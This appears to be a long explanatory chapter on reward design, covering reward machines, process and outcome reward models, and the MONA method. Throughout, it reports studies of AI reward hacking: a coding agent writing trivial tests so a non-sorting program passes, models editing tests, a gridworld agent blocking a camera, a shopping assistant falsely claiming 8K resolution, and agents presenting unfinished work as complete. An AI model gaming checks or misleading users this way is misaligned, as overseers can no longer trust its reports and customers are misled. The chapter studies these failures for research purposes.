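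A similar machine solves the grid task with six states, however large the grid: one for the start, one for each direction, and one for having turned. The washing-up robot needs to remember only whether it washed up on Monday. But a finite machine can't count without limit. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward Machines* that it can distinguish only those histories that regular expressions, a simple language for patterns in sequences, can describe. If the goal is for two flatmates to have washed up equally often after any number of evenings, the difference between their totals could grow beyond what any fixed number of states can record. Storing that difference as a number would be enough, but a machine that can store an arbitrarily large number is no longer finite.

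### Detecting help

In the table, the labelling function is always right. In practice it might be a camera, a tracker or another AI model, and its mistakes affect the reward. If it misses a fraction q of helicopter flights, flying earns 0.95q on average, so climbing is the better choice if q is below about 32%. False alarms can do more damage, because one is enough to put the machine permanently in "aided". If the labelling function checks hourly during a five-day climb, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, an unaided climber has only a 30% chance of getting through all 120 checks without one. The average reward for climbing then falls from 0.3 to about 0.09, and flying becomes the better choice once the labelling function misses more than about 9% of flights.

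*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) addresses unreliable detectors. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection, and detection errors lead them to learn the wrong machine. The paper's method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each event instead of treating every report as true. Suppose helicopters appear in one hour out of 10,000, and the detector detects 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After a single alarm, the chance that a helicopter really came is less than 1%. A system that takes this into account wouldn't count a five-day climb as a failure because of one alarm.

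This calculation requires knowing how often helicopters are used. An agent that earns more by flying unnoticed will use them more often, so a rate estimated from honest climbers would make the detector's warnings look less serious than they are. The problem is worse if the agent forges the record, because the errors are no longer random.

### Learning what the reward depends on

The designer also has to know which events matter, and recent work tries to learn this from data. Prob-IRM takes sequences of uncertain events, each labelled by whether the attempt reached the goal, failed for good or was unfinished. It searches for a simple machine that explains these outcomes, giving less weight to less certain sequences, and learns a new one when the agent's experience no longer seems to fit. In tests with different levels of noise, Parac and colleagues found that it did about as well as methods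 with handcrafted machines, and better than a neural network with a general-purpose memory. But something still has to recognise success. For the summit, a person who can tell aided from unaided ascents would have to judge the examples, even if they couldn't write down the rule.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use even less information in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their method uses no rewards or events, only the states an agent passes through and how it acts. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different pasts, those pasts must have led to different states of its reward machine. For example, if a mountaineer continues from a high camp after walking there, but goes home after getting a lift there, that suggests the lift matters. The method collects such pairs of pasts and searches for a labelling function and a machine that fit them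 all.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to a certain length contain all the information this search needs. That length is the number of world states times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed, so with ten positions and two machine states, histories of up to 40 steps are enough. Several machines may still fit the same behaviour. The mountaineer, for example, might object to help, or might dislike the company of people who arrive by helicopter. The researchers demonstrated the method only on grid worlds, and the theory assumes that the learner knows exactly how the agent would act after each history. In practice, the learner would have to estimate this from examples.

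Another approach, *ARM-FM* (2025), uses *foundation models*, large AI models trained on broad data, to turn descriptions in ordinary language into reward machines automatically. This saves the designer a lot of work, but descriptions can be ambiguous about details such as whether "an unaided ascent" allows bottled oxygen. Unless the designer specifies this, the model's interpretation becomes part of the objective. The designer should therefore at least read the resulting machine, which is much easier to read than a neural network if it has a few named states.

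A learner can also misunderstand why the past matters. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward only for entering a locked room, which it can do only after visiting another room that contains the key. Whether an attempt to enter earns the reward therefore depends on the past, and a learner may wrongly conclude that visiting the key room is part of the goal. The paper proposes first learning a separate machine for how the past affects what the agent can do, and then looking for any history that the reward itself still depends on.

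A step can matter instrumentally, as a means to an outcome, or constitutively, as part of what makes the outcome good. An agent that finds the door already open should walk straight in, but a climber who finds a helicopter waiting still has to climb. A learner that has only ever seen locked doors can't tell from the rewards alone whether unlocking them is a means or part of the goal.

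## Marking the steps of a mathematical solution

The person who sets the reward also has to decide whether a step is a means or part of the goal. A teacher marking homework can check only the final answer or go through the working line by line. Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to solve mathematical problems, because the model writes out its working before it answers.

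Training on step marks usually starts with the model writing many solutions to each problem, one step per line. People or programs mark the steps as right or wrong. Developers then train a second model, a *process reward model*, to predict the mark each step would get, so that nobody has to mark every new solution by hand. An *outcome reward model* learns instead from whole solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer is right.

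Either kind of reward model can pick the best of many finished solutions or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the first model to write solutions that score well. The reward model's mistakes matter far more in the second use, because training pushes the first model toward whatever scores well, including solutions that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

### Right answers with wrong working

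Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school problems whose answers are all whole numbers. One version of their model learned from answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended in the right number, and repeated the cycle. Another learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written.

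The researchers measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The *trace error* is the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated the trace error from 200 problems per model.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
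| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on answers alone left many more errors in the working. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on answers alone correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the figure. Its answer of 12 is right, so a reward for right answers reinforces the nonsensical statement as well as the correct arithmetic.

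For the process reward model, annotators read 1,560 solutions and pointed out the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 marks. People found this hard to do consistently. The trace error of 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step and 31.7% if one objection were enough, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% means little.

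Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's verdicts matched the human step marks more often (85%) than they matched the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant that manipulates its users, by contrast, may get better satisfaction ratings because of the manipulation.

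### Eight hundred thousand marks

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI then ran a much larger comparison on harder problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They marked a step positive if it was correct and sensible and made progress toward the answer, neutral if it was correct and sensible but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, they stopped marking a solution at the first negative step.

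The researchers mostly showed people solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because the model must have rated at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made the marks about 2.6 times as useful as marks on randomly chosen solutions.

The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. When they used the process reward model to choose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer, a much higher share than with the outcome reward model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote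 61.3%.

Step marks could have done better than outcome labels because they don't reward lucky answers or because they show where a solution went wrong. To separate these explanations, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model to label training data for smaller ones. They trained one small model on step marks and another only on whether the large model accepted the whole solution, so the second model's labels also penalised right answers with bad working. The model trained on step marks still did better, so the location of the mistake must be useful. If a twelve-step solution fails, an outcome label shows only that something is wrong, whereas step marks might show that the first seven steps are sound and the eighth isn't.

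Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and DeepMind's to scale. In their data, a small number of step marks did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step marks did better when there were many of both.

However, they did not train the solution-writing model to score well on the step marks. The process reward model only chose among solutions that the solution-writing model would have written anyway, so training had not pushed the solution-writing model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

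### When step marks help

Models have since become far better at mathematics, and most work on training with checkable rewards has rewarded only the final answer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to the comparison, using a very small model and grade-school problems. Their program compared each calculation with those in a reference solution and rewarded the share that matched. The model trained this way answered 63.7% of test problems correctly, against 53.8% for a model rewarded only for the final answer.

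The step-trained model's working was worse, though. On a sample of 45 questions, about 10 of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 18 for the answer-trained model. Its solutions were also furthest from the proper number of steps. According to the paper's abstract, step rewards produce more valid working, but the reported figures contradict this. The model trained with a reward weighted 90% to steps and 10% to the answer had the most well-formed solutions, 27, and still got 61.1% of answers right. The sample is small, but it shows that rewarding correct steps doesn't necessarily produce a coherent argument.

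Step marks can also be cheaper to obtain than they used to be. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked a model to think about a solution, mark each step and then judge whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only the final judgment. After training on just 3,200 solutions, the model's score on a test of finding the first faulty step rose from 60.3 to 85.2. A different model trained on the human marks of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5.

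Fan and colleagues derive a condition for when this should work. Let Z be the model's written thoughts, Y the true step marks, D whether the answer is right, and R what the model can tell before it starts thinking. If P_e is its rate of wrong verdicts, then:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information about the steps that the thoughts must contain. On the right side, H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e. Suppose the model starts by giving equal odds to the answer being right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and ends up wrong 10% of the time, so H_b(P_e) is 0.47 bits. If the step marks settle whether the answer is right, the last term is 0 and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the step marks leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the result, the bound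 is negative, so it doesn't require the thoughts to contain any information about the steps.

Mathematics is close to the first case, while tasks such as browsing or customer service are often closer to the second. When Fan and colleagues tried the same kind of model on these tasks, its accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Another method saves human marking but takes a lot of computation. It generates many continuations from a step and marks the step by how many reach the right answer. The mark measures how promising the step is, not whether it is correct. If the model writes that there are two days in a day, but every continuation still reaches the right answer of 12, the false step gets full marks.

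Outside mathematics, it can be unclear what counts as a correct step. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search documents before answering, and compares one model's marks for their steps with a stronger model's. Agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models marked reasoning steps by whether they added useful new information, which is largely a matter of opinion.

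The case for step marks is therefore strongest when competent judges agree about the steps and either the model rarely reaches the right answer or nobody can check its answers. If only right answers matter, a reliable answer check removes much of the advantage of step marks.

### Evidence for the answer, or something wanted for itself

Some people want step marks as evidence that the answer is right. This dependence is instrumental, because they could stop marking steps if they had a perfect answer key. A teacher who wants to show a student how to solve the problem would still need sound working, because the key doesn't explain the solution.

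A finished solution differs from an ascent of Everest because it carries its working with it. A reader can check a proof years later without having watched anyone write it. If the designer only wants a valid derivation, an end-state objective can score the finished page, provided that it reads the whole page. But if the answer has to have come *from* the derivation, the page is only a record. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps may not match the computation inside the network. (Whether it matters that a person did the mathematics is a further question, which a later case takes up.)

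Checking the final answer isn't enough for a teacher who wants to mark the steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crude enough evaluator gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Some rewards for intermediate steps don't meet the teacher's need either, even though they are given at every step.

The clearest example is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It adds a bonus at each step to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state looks. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus:

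F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The subtraction stops an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. With γ = 1, moving forward, undoing the move and moving forward again earns no more than moving forward once. Over a history of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel, because the sum adds each one when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts it, with the same discount, when the agent leaves. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping* sum.

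Suppose γ is 0.9, and the state records only the latest result on the page. The blank page has potential 0 and the finished answer has potential 10. One solution reaches the answer by a sound derivation, and another by empty remarks followed by a guess.

| Solution | Potential after each step | Bonus at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 4, 6, 10 | 3.6, 1.4, 3.0 | 7.29 |
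| Empty remarks, then a guess | 1, 2, 10 | 0.9, 0.8, 7.0 | 7.29 |

The derivation receives more reward at first, but the guess receives enough at the end to make the totals equal. The totals are equal for any potential and any two histories of the same length with the same start and end. Such shaping can help a learner find a good route, but it can't make one route preferable to another.

Putting the whole text into the state makes the two solutions end in different states, so a designer could try to avoid this by giving those states different potentials. The bonus then amounts to a new reward for the finished page and may change which behaviour is best. Designers rule that out by setting the potential of every final state to 0, which gives every history from the same start the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), whatever its length.

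The rewards for the washing-up robot in the previous case also telescope. They could represent a preference about the route because the term left after cancellation was U(h), a utility that depended on the whole history.

Shaping is only one way to reward steps. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for any step reward to be safe for someone who cares only about the outcome. After each history h, let A_process(h) be the set of actions that are best for the total step reward, and A_outcome(h) the set that are best for the final result. Everything that is optimal for the step reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every h:

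A_process(h) ⊆ A_outcome(h)

The condition requires one set to lie inside the other, but the two needn't be equal. If a derivation and a guess are equally likely to end in the right answer, a step reward can favour the derivation and still satisfy the condition. Shaping leaves ties as they are, so it can't do this.

Now suppose that guessing from a familiar pattern gives the right answer 90% of the time, while deriving the answer succeeds 80% of the time because the model sometimes makes mistakes. The outcome reward favours guessing, so a step reward that makes the model derive the answer has to violate the condition. Someone who wants right answers would consider this a defect, but the teacher uses the step reward precisely to make the model derive the answer even when guessing is more accurate.

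Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task in which an agent pays to consult imperfect tools and then names a hidden target. Models trained on the final result behaved much like the best possible planner, while models trained on the immediate progress of each step looked only one move ahead. The researchers then gradually gave each action more credit for later progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the step reward stopped violating the condition on their test histories, and by then the models' choices were close to the best planner's. A formula supplied the step rewards in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about reward models that make mistakes.

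### Empty, padded and unfinished solutions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that marking steps filters out shortcuts in general. Their theorem assumes that a model relying on a shortcut can't produce intermediate steps that pass inspection, which is most of what they need to prove. They add that an imperfect reward model is good enough as long as its blind spots differ from those of the model it scores. Reinforcement learning tends to undermine that condition because it rewards a model for finding the reward model's blind spots.

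Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained a process reward model on the human marks from Lightman and colleagues and used it as the reward for training several models. One model, already specialised in mathematics, collapsed within 50 rounds of training. The collapsed models wrote empty or nearly empty replies, sometimes only line breaks, and the process reward model scored these replies at about 0.65 out of 1.

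A second process reward model learned without human marks, from the probabilities a language model gave to a plus or minus sign after each step. It worked better than the first. Two models specialised in mathematics finished training on it without visible reward hacking, and the smaller one scored about 4 points higher than a version trained on answer checks. But a general-purpose model learned another exploit. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it received a reward of 0.99 for a response that correctly explained that there were two cases to consider, wrote them down and stopped.

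Part of the problem is turning step marks into a single score. Suppose a complete solution has four steps, marked 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. A padded version adds four true but empty remarks, each marked 0.98, and a third solution consists of only one such remark.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, four steps | 3.70 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Complete, with padding | 7.62 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
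| One true remark, then stop | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

None of these rules gives the plain complete solution the highest score. A sum favours padding, and the other three favour stopping early. PURE, a method that Gadetsky and colleagues used in their training, replaces the sum with roughly the lowest mark, so extra steps can't raise the score. Its developers found that this delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it, and the last column shows one reason.

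Neutral marks were meant for steps that are true but useless. In an early phase of the marking for Lightman and colleagues, people built solutions one step at a time from the model's suggestions, and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. A designer can count neutral steps as failures, but then a process reward model has to detect progress as well as truth, and progress is harder to judge.

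In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare process reward models with outcome reward models and hand-written rules. They rate process reward models as the most versatile, and outcome reward models as cheaper, easier to apply to new subjects and the hardest to exploit. Solutions average 7.1 steps in one common test and 13.4 in another, so marking each step takes several times as many labels as marking only the outcome.

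The survey warns that models may exploit step marking by writing wordy but empty steps. It cites the standard deviation of length in the human-marked data, which is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. This is weak evidence, because varied step lengths don't show that a model gains anything by padding. The collapsed training runs are much better evidence. The survey's high rating for outcome reward models also assumes that the answer is what matters, whereas a teacher would see Tyrion's masks as a successful exploit of an outcome reward.

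An obvious repair is to check the final answer as well, so that a solution that stops early would get no credit for its result. Gadetsky and colleagues added answer checks for 10% of the training problems. This didn't reliably delay the collapse, and in one case the collapse came sooner. They didn't vary the share of problems checked or the weight of the check, so a stronger version might work. Zheng and colleagues describe two other repairs. PROF filters out training examples in which the step marks don't match the result. CoLD estimates how much of a mark is due to length alone and corrects for it.

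Other repairs replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step marks bring back the weakness that answer checks had removed, and instead checks that each operation's inputs and outputs match their declared types. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases step marks for written proofs on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. A proof checker rejects a false step even if it sounds plausible. But someone has to check that the formal statement means the same as the written one, and the checker will accept a proof full of true but pointless lines.

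### Cheating that doesn't work

Developers who train a detector for cheating also have to choose whether to judge results or conduct. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a language model at programming problems. In some of them, the model could edit the tests that graded its program, so it could get a pass by deleting a test that the program failed. If the program also failed another test, the deletion didn't earn a pass, but the model had still tried to cheat.

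The researchers labelled the attempts in two ways. One label recorded whether the final files showed a shortcut, such as a changed test or a hard-coded answer. The other also required the shortcut to succeed, so the program had to pass the visible tests but fail a hidden set. They trained detectors on each label and measured how often a detector scored an attempt with a shortcut higher than an attempt at the same problem without one. Random scoring would give a result of about 0.5.

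When the model could edit the tests, detectors that learned from successful cheating scored between 0.88 and 0.99 at finding successful cheating, but between 0.13 and 0.65 at finding all attempted cheating. Detectors that learned from behaviour scored between 0.96 and 1.00 at finding all attempted cheating. A score below 0.5 means that a detector often rated honest runs as more suspicious than cheating ones, probably because failed cheating had counted as innocent in its training. The gap was much smaller when the model couldn't edit the tests.

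In 150 runs with locked tests, the model took a shortcut and its program passed the hidden tests anyway. These runs are the programming equivalent of Tyrion's masks. A label based on successful cheating leaves them out.

The difference matters most when a detector supplies a penalty in training. A penalty only for successful cheating leaves a model free to keep trying until something works. When Jiang and colleagues used strong penalties from a detector trained on behaviour, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct programs. But their labels come from the finished files, so a model that cheated and then restored the files could still count as honest.

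## A coding agent that writes its own tests

A programming agent that can edit its tests can cheat by changing them. Developers can guard against this simply by restoring the original tests before scoring the program, as the 2025 paper *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* does. But this requires original tests, and a request in ordinary language often comes without any. Someone then has to write tests based on the request, and developers may leave that to the agent too.

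In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve short programming problems in two steps. The agent first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. Another model rated whether each input was valid and each output correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

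After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with the input 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. That list is already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed all ten tests. Sorting the list would have taken only one more word of code, but a small penalty for long programs gave the program that didn't sort a slightly higher score. Later in training, the agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always gave the same answer.

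### Two steps that only pay together

Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, an unwanted strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient alone. In *single-step* reward hacking, one unwanted action earns a high reward by itself. The sorting trick needs both steps because writing an easy test earns no more immediate reward than writing a demanding one, and a program that returns its input fails a demanding test.

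Rewarding each step separately doesn't prevent this, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. At step t, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest average value of:

R(s_t, a_t) + γR(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ²R(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It drops all the later rewards and adds a forecast:

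R(s_t, a_t) + A(s_t, a_t)

Here A is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out, and can be a person, a trained model or a hand-written rule. Training optimizes only one step ahead, so any foresight it rewards has to come from the overseer.

In the test-writing experiment, both methods used the same feedback, and the test ratings served as the approval. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the choice of tests. For example, well-rated tests might earn 0.1 and a program that passes everything might earn 1, while the agent can pass 70% of a demanding set of tests.

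| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Value of writing these tests, ordinary training | Value of writing these tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demanding tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests by 0.3. Under MONA the two sets of tests tie, so the agent no longer gains by making its second step easier. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram of the agent's incentives to prove more generally that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

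However, a tie gives the agent no reason to write demanding tests either. It probably kept writing reasonable ones because it already tended to do so before training. The ratings may even have slightly favoured easy tests, since the agent is less likely to make mistakes in them. An overseer who also rated coverage would give the agent a reason to write good tests.

Approval resembles the shaping bonuses in the previous case, but those bonuses cancel out when an agent sums them over a whole history. A MONA agent considers each step on its own, so approval can determine which route it takes.

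The idea is older than its name. Paul Christiano proposed agents that follow an overseer's approval in 2014, and Steven Byrnes discussed a version of this in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. In the comments on a post about the MONA paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Rohin Shah separates two choices that people often confuse: whether to judge steps or results, and whether rewards for later steps should influence earlier ones. Marking the steps of a mathematical solution settles only the first choice, while MONA mainly changes the second.

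### Measured reward and true reward

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The agents with ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, which came from their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on tests that the researchers had kept back, and they kept improving throughout training. Both kinds of agent tried the easy-test trick during training, so never finding it can't be the reason the MONA agents didn't come to rely on it.

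The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without this prompt, it was already too good at such problems to improve much. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what each method encourages, but it doesn't show how often a normal coding agent would learn the trick.

A second experiment used a longer trick in a simple grid world, based on an example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a four-by-four board and should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and still get both into the hole. The intended solution scores 0.92 if it takes 8 moves, and the trick scores 1.75 if it takes 25.

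*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original team's released results for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA could also remove the trick from an agent that had used it every time at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering such tricks.

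The overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good, because its approval was based on a calculation of how well an agent that always behaved as intended would do from each position. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, it could do well without blocking the camera if it looked the right number of steps ahead. When it looked too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. The agent could safely look further ahead when the trick needed more steps, but a designer who hasn't thought of the trick won't know how many steps it needs.

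### Judging before or after the result

In another two-step task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what happens. To judge the agent's first step, they let a *frozen* model, one that training no longer changes, carry out the second step, and used the resulting reward as the approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to write a first step that led the frozen model to complete the hack, even though the agent no longer had a reason to set up its own next step.

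The same would probably happen with the tests. If a frozen programmer wrote a program for each set of tests, and the approval was the share of those tests the program passed, the easiest set would get the highest approval.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore order kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. In one of the safest, overseers ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have overseers judge whether the step will be useful if the agent carries on, since evaluating a plan is easier than making one. A prediction market would allow more ambitious plans, but its traders might predict that a step will lead to a high reward without considering whether anyone wants what the agent does to earn it. If overseers wait for the real result and pass the reward back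 to the earlier step, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some feedback is probably harmless. For an agent that books restaurant tables, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate effect of each click, which should prevent many silly mistakes.

There is also a good argument for judging advice after seeing its result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings of their advice. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, one assistant learned to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Ratings rose while customers made worse purchases. The researchers then had another model simulate what would happen after the purchase, and showed the evaluator that outcome before collecting the ratings.

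They tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the customer's requirement, and up to 1 if it did, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met it. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Assistant | Rating straight after the advice (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | Average purchase score | Share who regretted their decision |
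|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so customers couldn't tell at the time which assistant was misleading people. An overseer who judges an action before seeing its outcome can make the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this is single-step reward hacking, which MONA was never meant to stop, and that showing overseers the outcome brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks. They prefer to judge in advance and use other methods against single misleading steps.

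The better approach seems to depend on who controls the evidence about the result. A shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution by describing it, so looking at the outcome corrects the false claim. The test-writing agent produces the evidence itself, so a perfect score on its own tests gives the overseer very little information.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

A MONA agent can still gain from a single bad step that looks good. In some runs, the agent wrote a long list of conditions that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for length eventually outweighed the gain, but MONA itself did not prevent the behaviour. The agent also has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast. Letting it explain its actions can make this easier, because an overseer who approves persuasive explanations trains the agent to be persuasive.

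Farquhar and colleagues think that single steps are usually easier to judge and less dangerous, if the designer keeps them small. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some support for the first claim. It gave programming agents problems where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model was very good at spotting clear cheating, and adding hidden tests helped only a little. But a judge that detects cheating well may still be a bad source of reward. In an early trial for *CoHARL* (2026), the reward combined tests with a judge's opinion, and the rate at which an agent falsely presented work as complete rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

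An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that nobody foresaw. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. A MONA agent can still do better than one that imitates an expert. If the approval for each possible action is the total reward the expert would go on to earn after it, then an agent that always picks the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement theorem. For example, the agent can choose an unusual move that would leave the expert in a stronger position, but it won't find a move that helps only if several more unusual moves follow.

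Even perfect training can't guarantee that a model will avoid harmful results. Each step towards a harmful result might look like the best one at the time, or the model might have its own goals and take a step that commits it to them later.

The MONA paper advised against using MONA on the systems available at the time, and Shah then saw little serious reward hacking in practice. Shah's judgement holds up poorly now, as the audit of programming benchmarks described earlier shows. But a common method in that audit was looking up the stored solution, which developers can detect and block. The case for giving up performance to use MONA is stronger when the overseer can't recognise the bad strategy at all.

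### Later work on approval and tests

The core team has since moved on to other projects. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists MONA as a remedy for deception over several steps, but the evidence has grown slowly. Heath reran the simpler version of the grid world and tried replacing its ideal overseer with a learned one. One model estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the trick, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

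The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could make the agent competent, but it could also lead it to block the camera.

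Other researchers have worked on the tests themselves. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), many people regard running a test suite as the most reliable reward for programming tasks, although wrong programs sometimes pass. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test just because correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give two models opposing rewards. One receives more when its program passes, and the other when its tests expose a fault. The system also discards repeated tests and keeps a record of tests that earlier programs failed.

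The second model would earn very little for producing ten copies of a sorted list. The resulting coding models did better than ones trained on human-written tests at all three model sizes. But the system checks every new test against a known correct program. Without this check, the second model could earn rewards for impossible tests. MONA doesn't need a correct program, so it is more relevant to tasks where nobody has one.

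### Approving a climb one step at a time

Tests matter to most software users as evidence that the program works. MONA could also protect a process that matters for its own sake, if the overseer recognises that value.

In the Everest example, ordinary training needed a penalty large enough to outweigh the helicopter's better chance of reaching the summit. A MONA agent ignores the later reward for reaching the summit when it decides whether to board, so the overseer only has to give boarding less approval than the next step on foot. This works only if boarding and arriving are separate steps, because otherwise the agent gets the summit reward in the same step as it boards.

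But overseers approve of an action based on how useful they expect it to be, so an overseer who cares only about reaching the summit would approve more of boarding the helicopter than of walking on. The agent would then board it. MONA also can't reward a good process that the overseer fails to recognise. If a climber leaves the fixed ropes to make the ascent without aid, an overseer who thinks the climber is lost will disapprove.

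MONA also reduces the incentive to manufacture a valuable history. In the earlier case, the guardian ruined a young person's first year to earn a later bonus. Under MONA, that bonus wouldn't count towards the first-year decision. An overseer would disapprove of the harm if they forecast the young person's welfare, but would approve if they forecast the guardian's score, which includes the bonus.

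## A recommender system that can change its users' tastes

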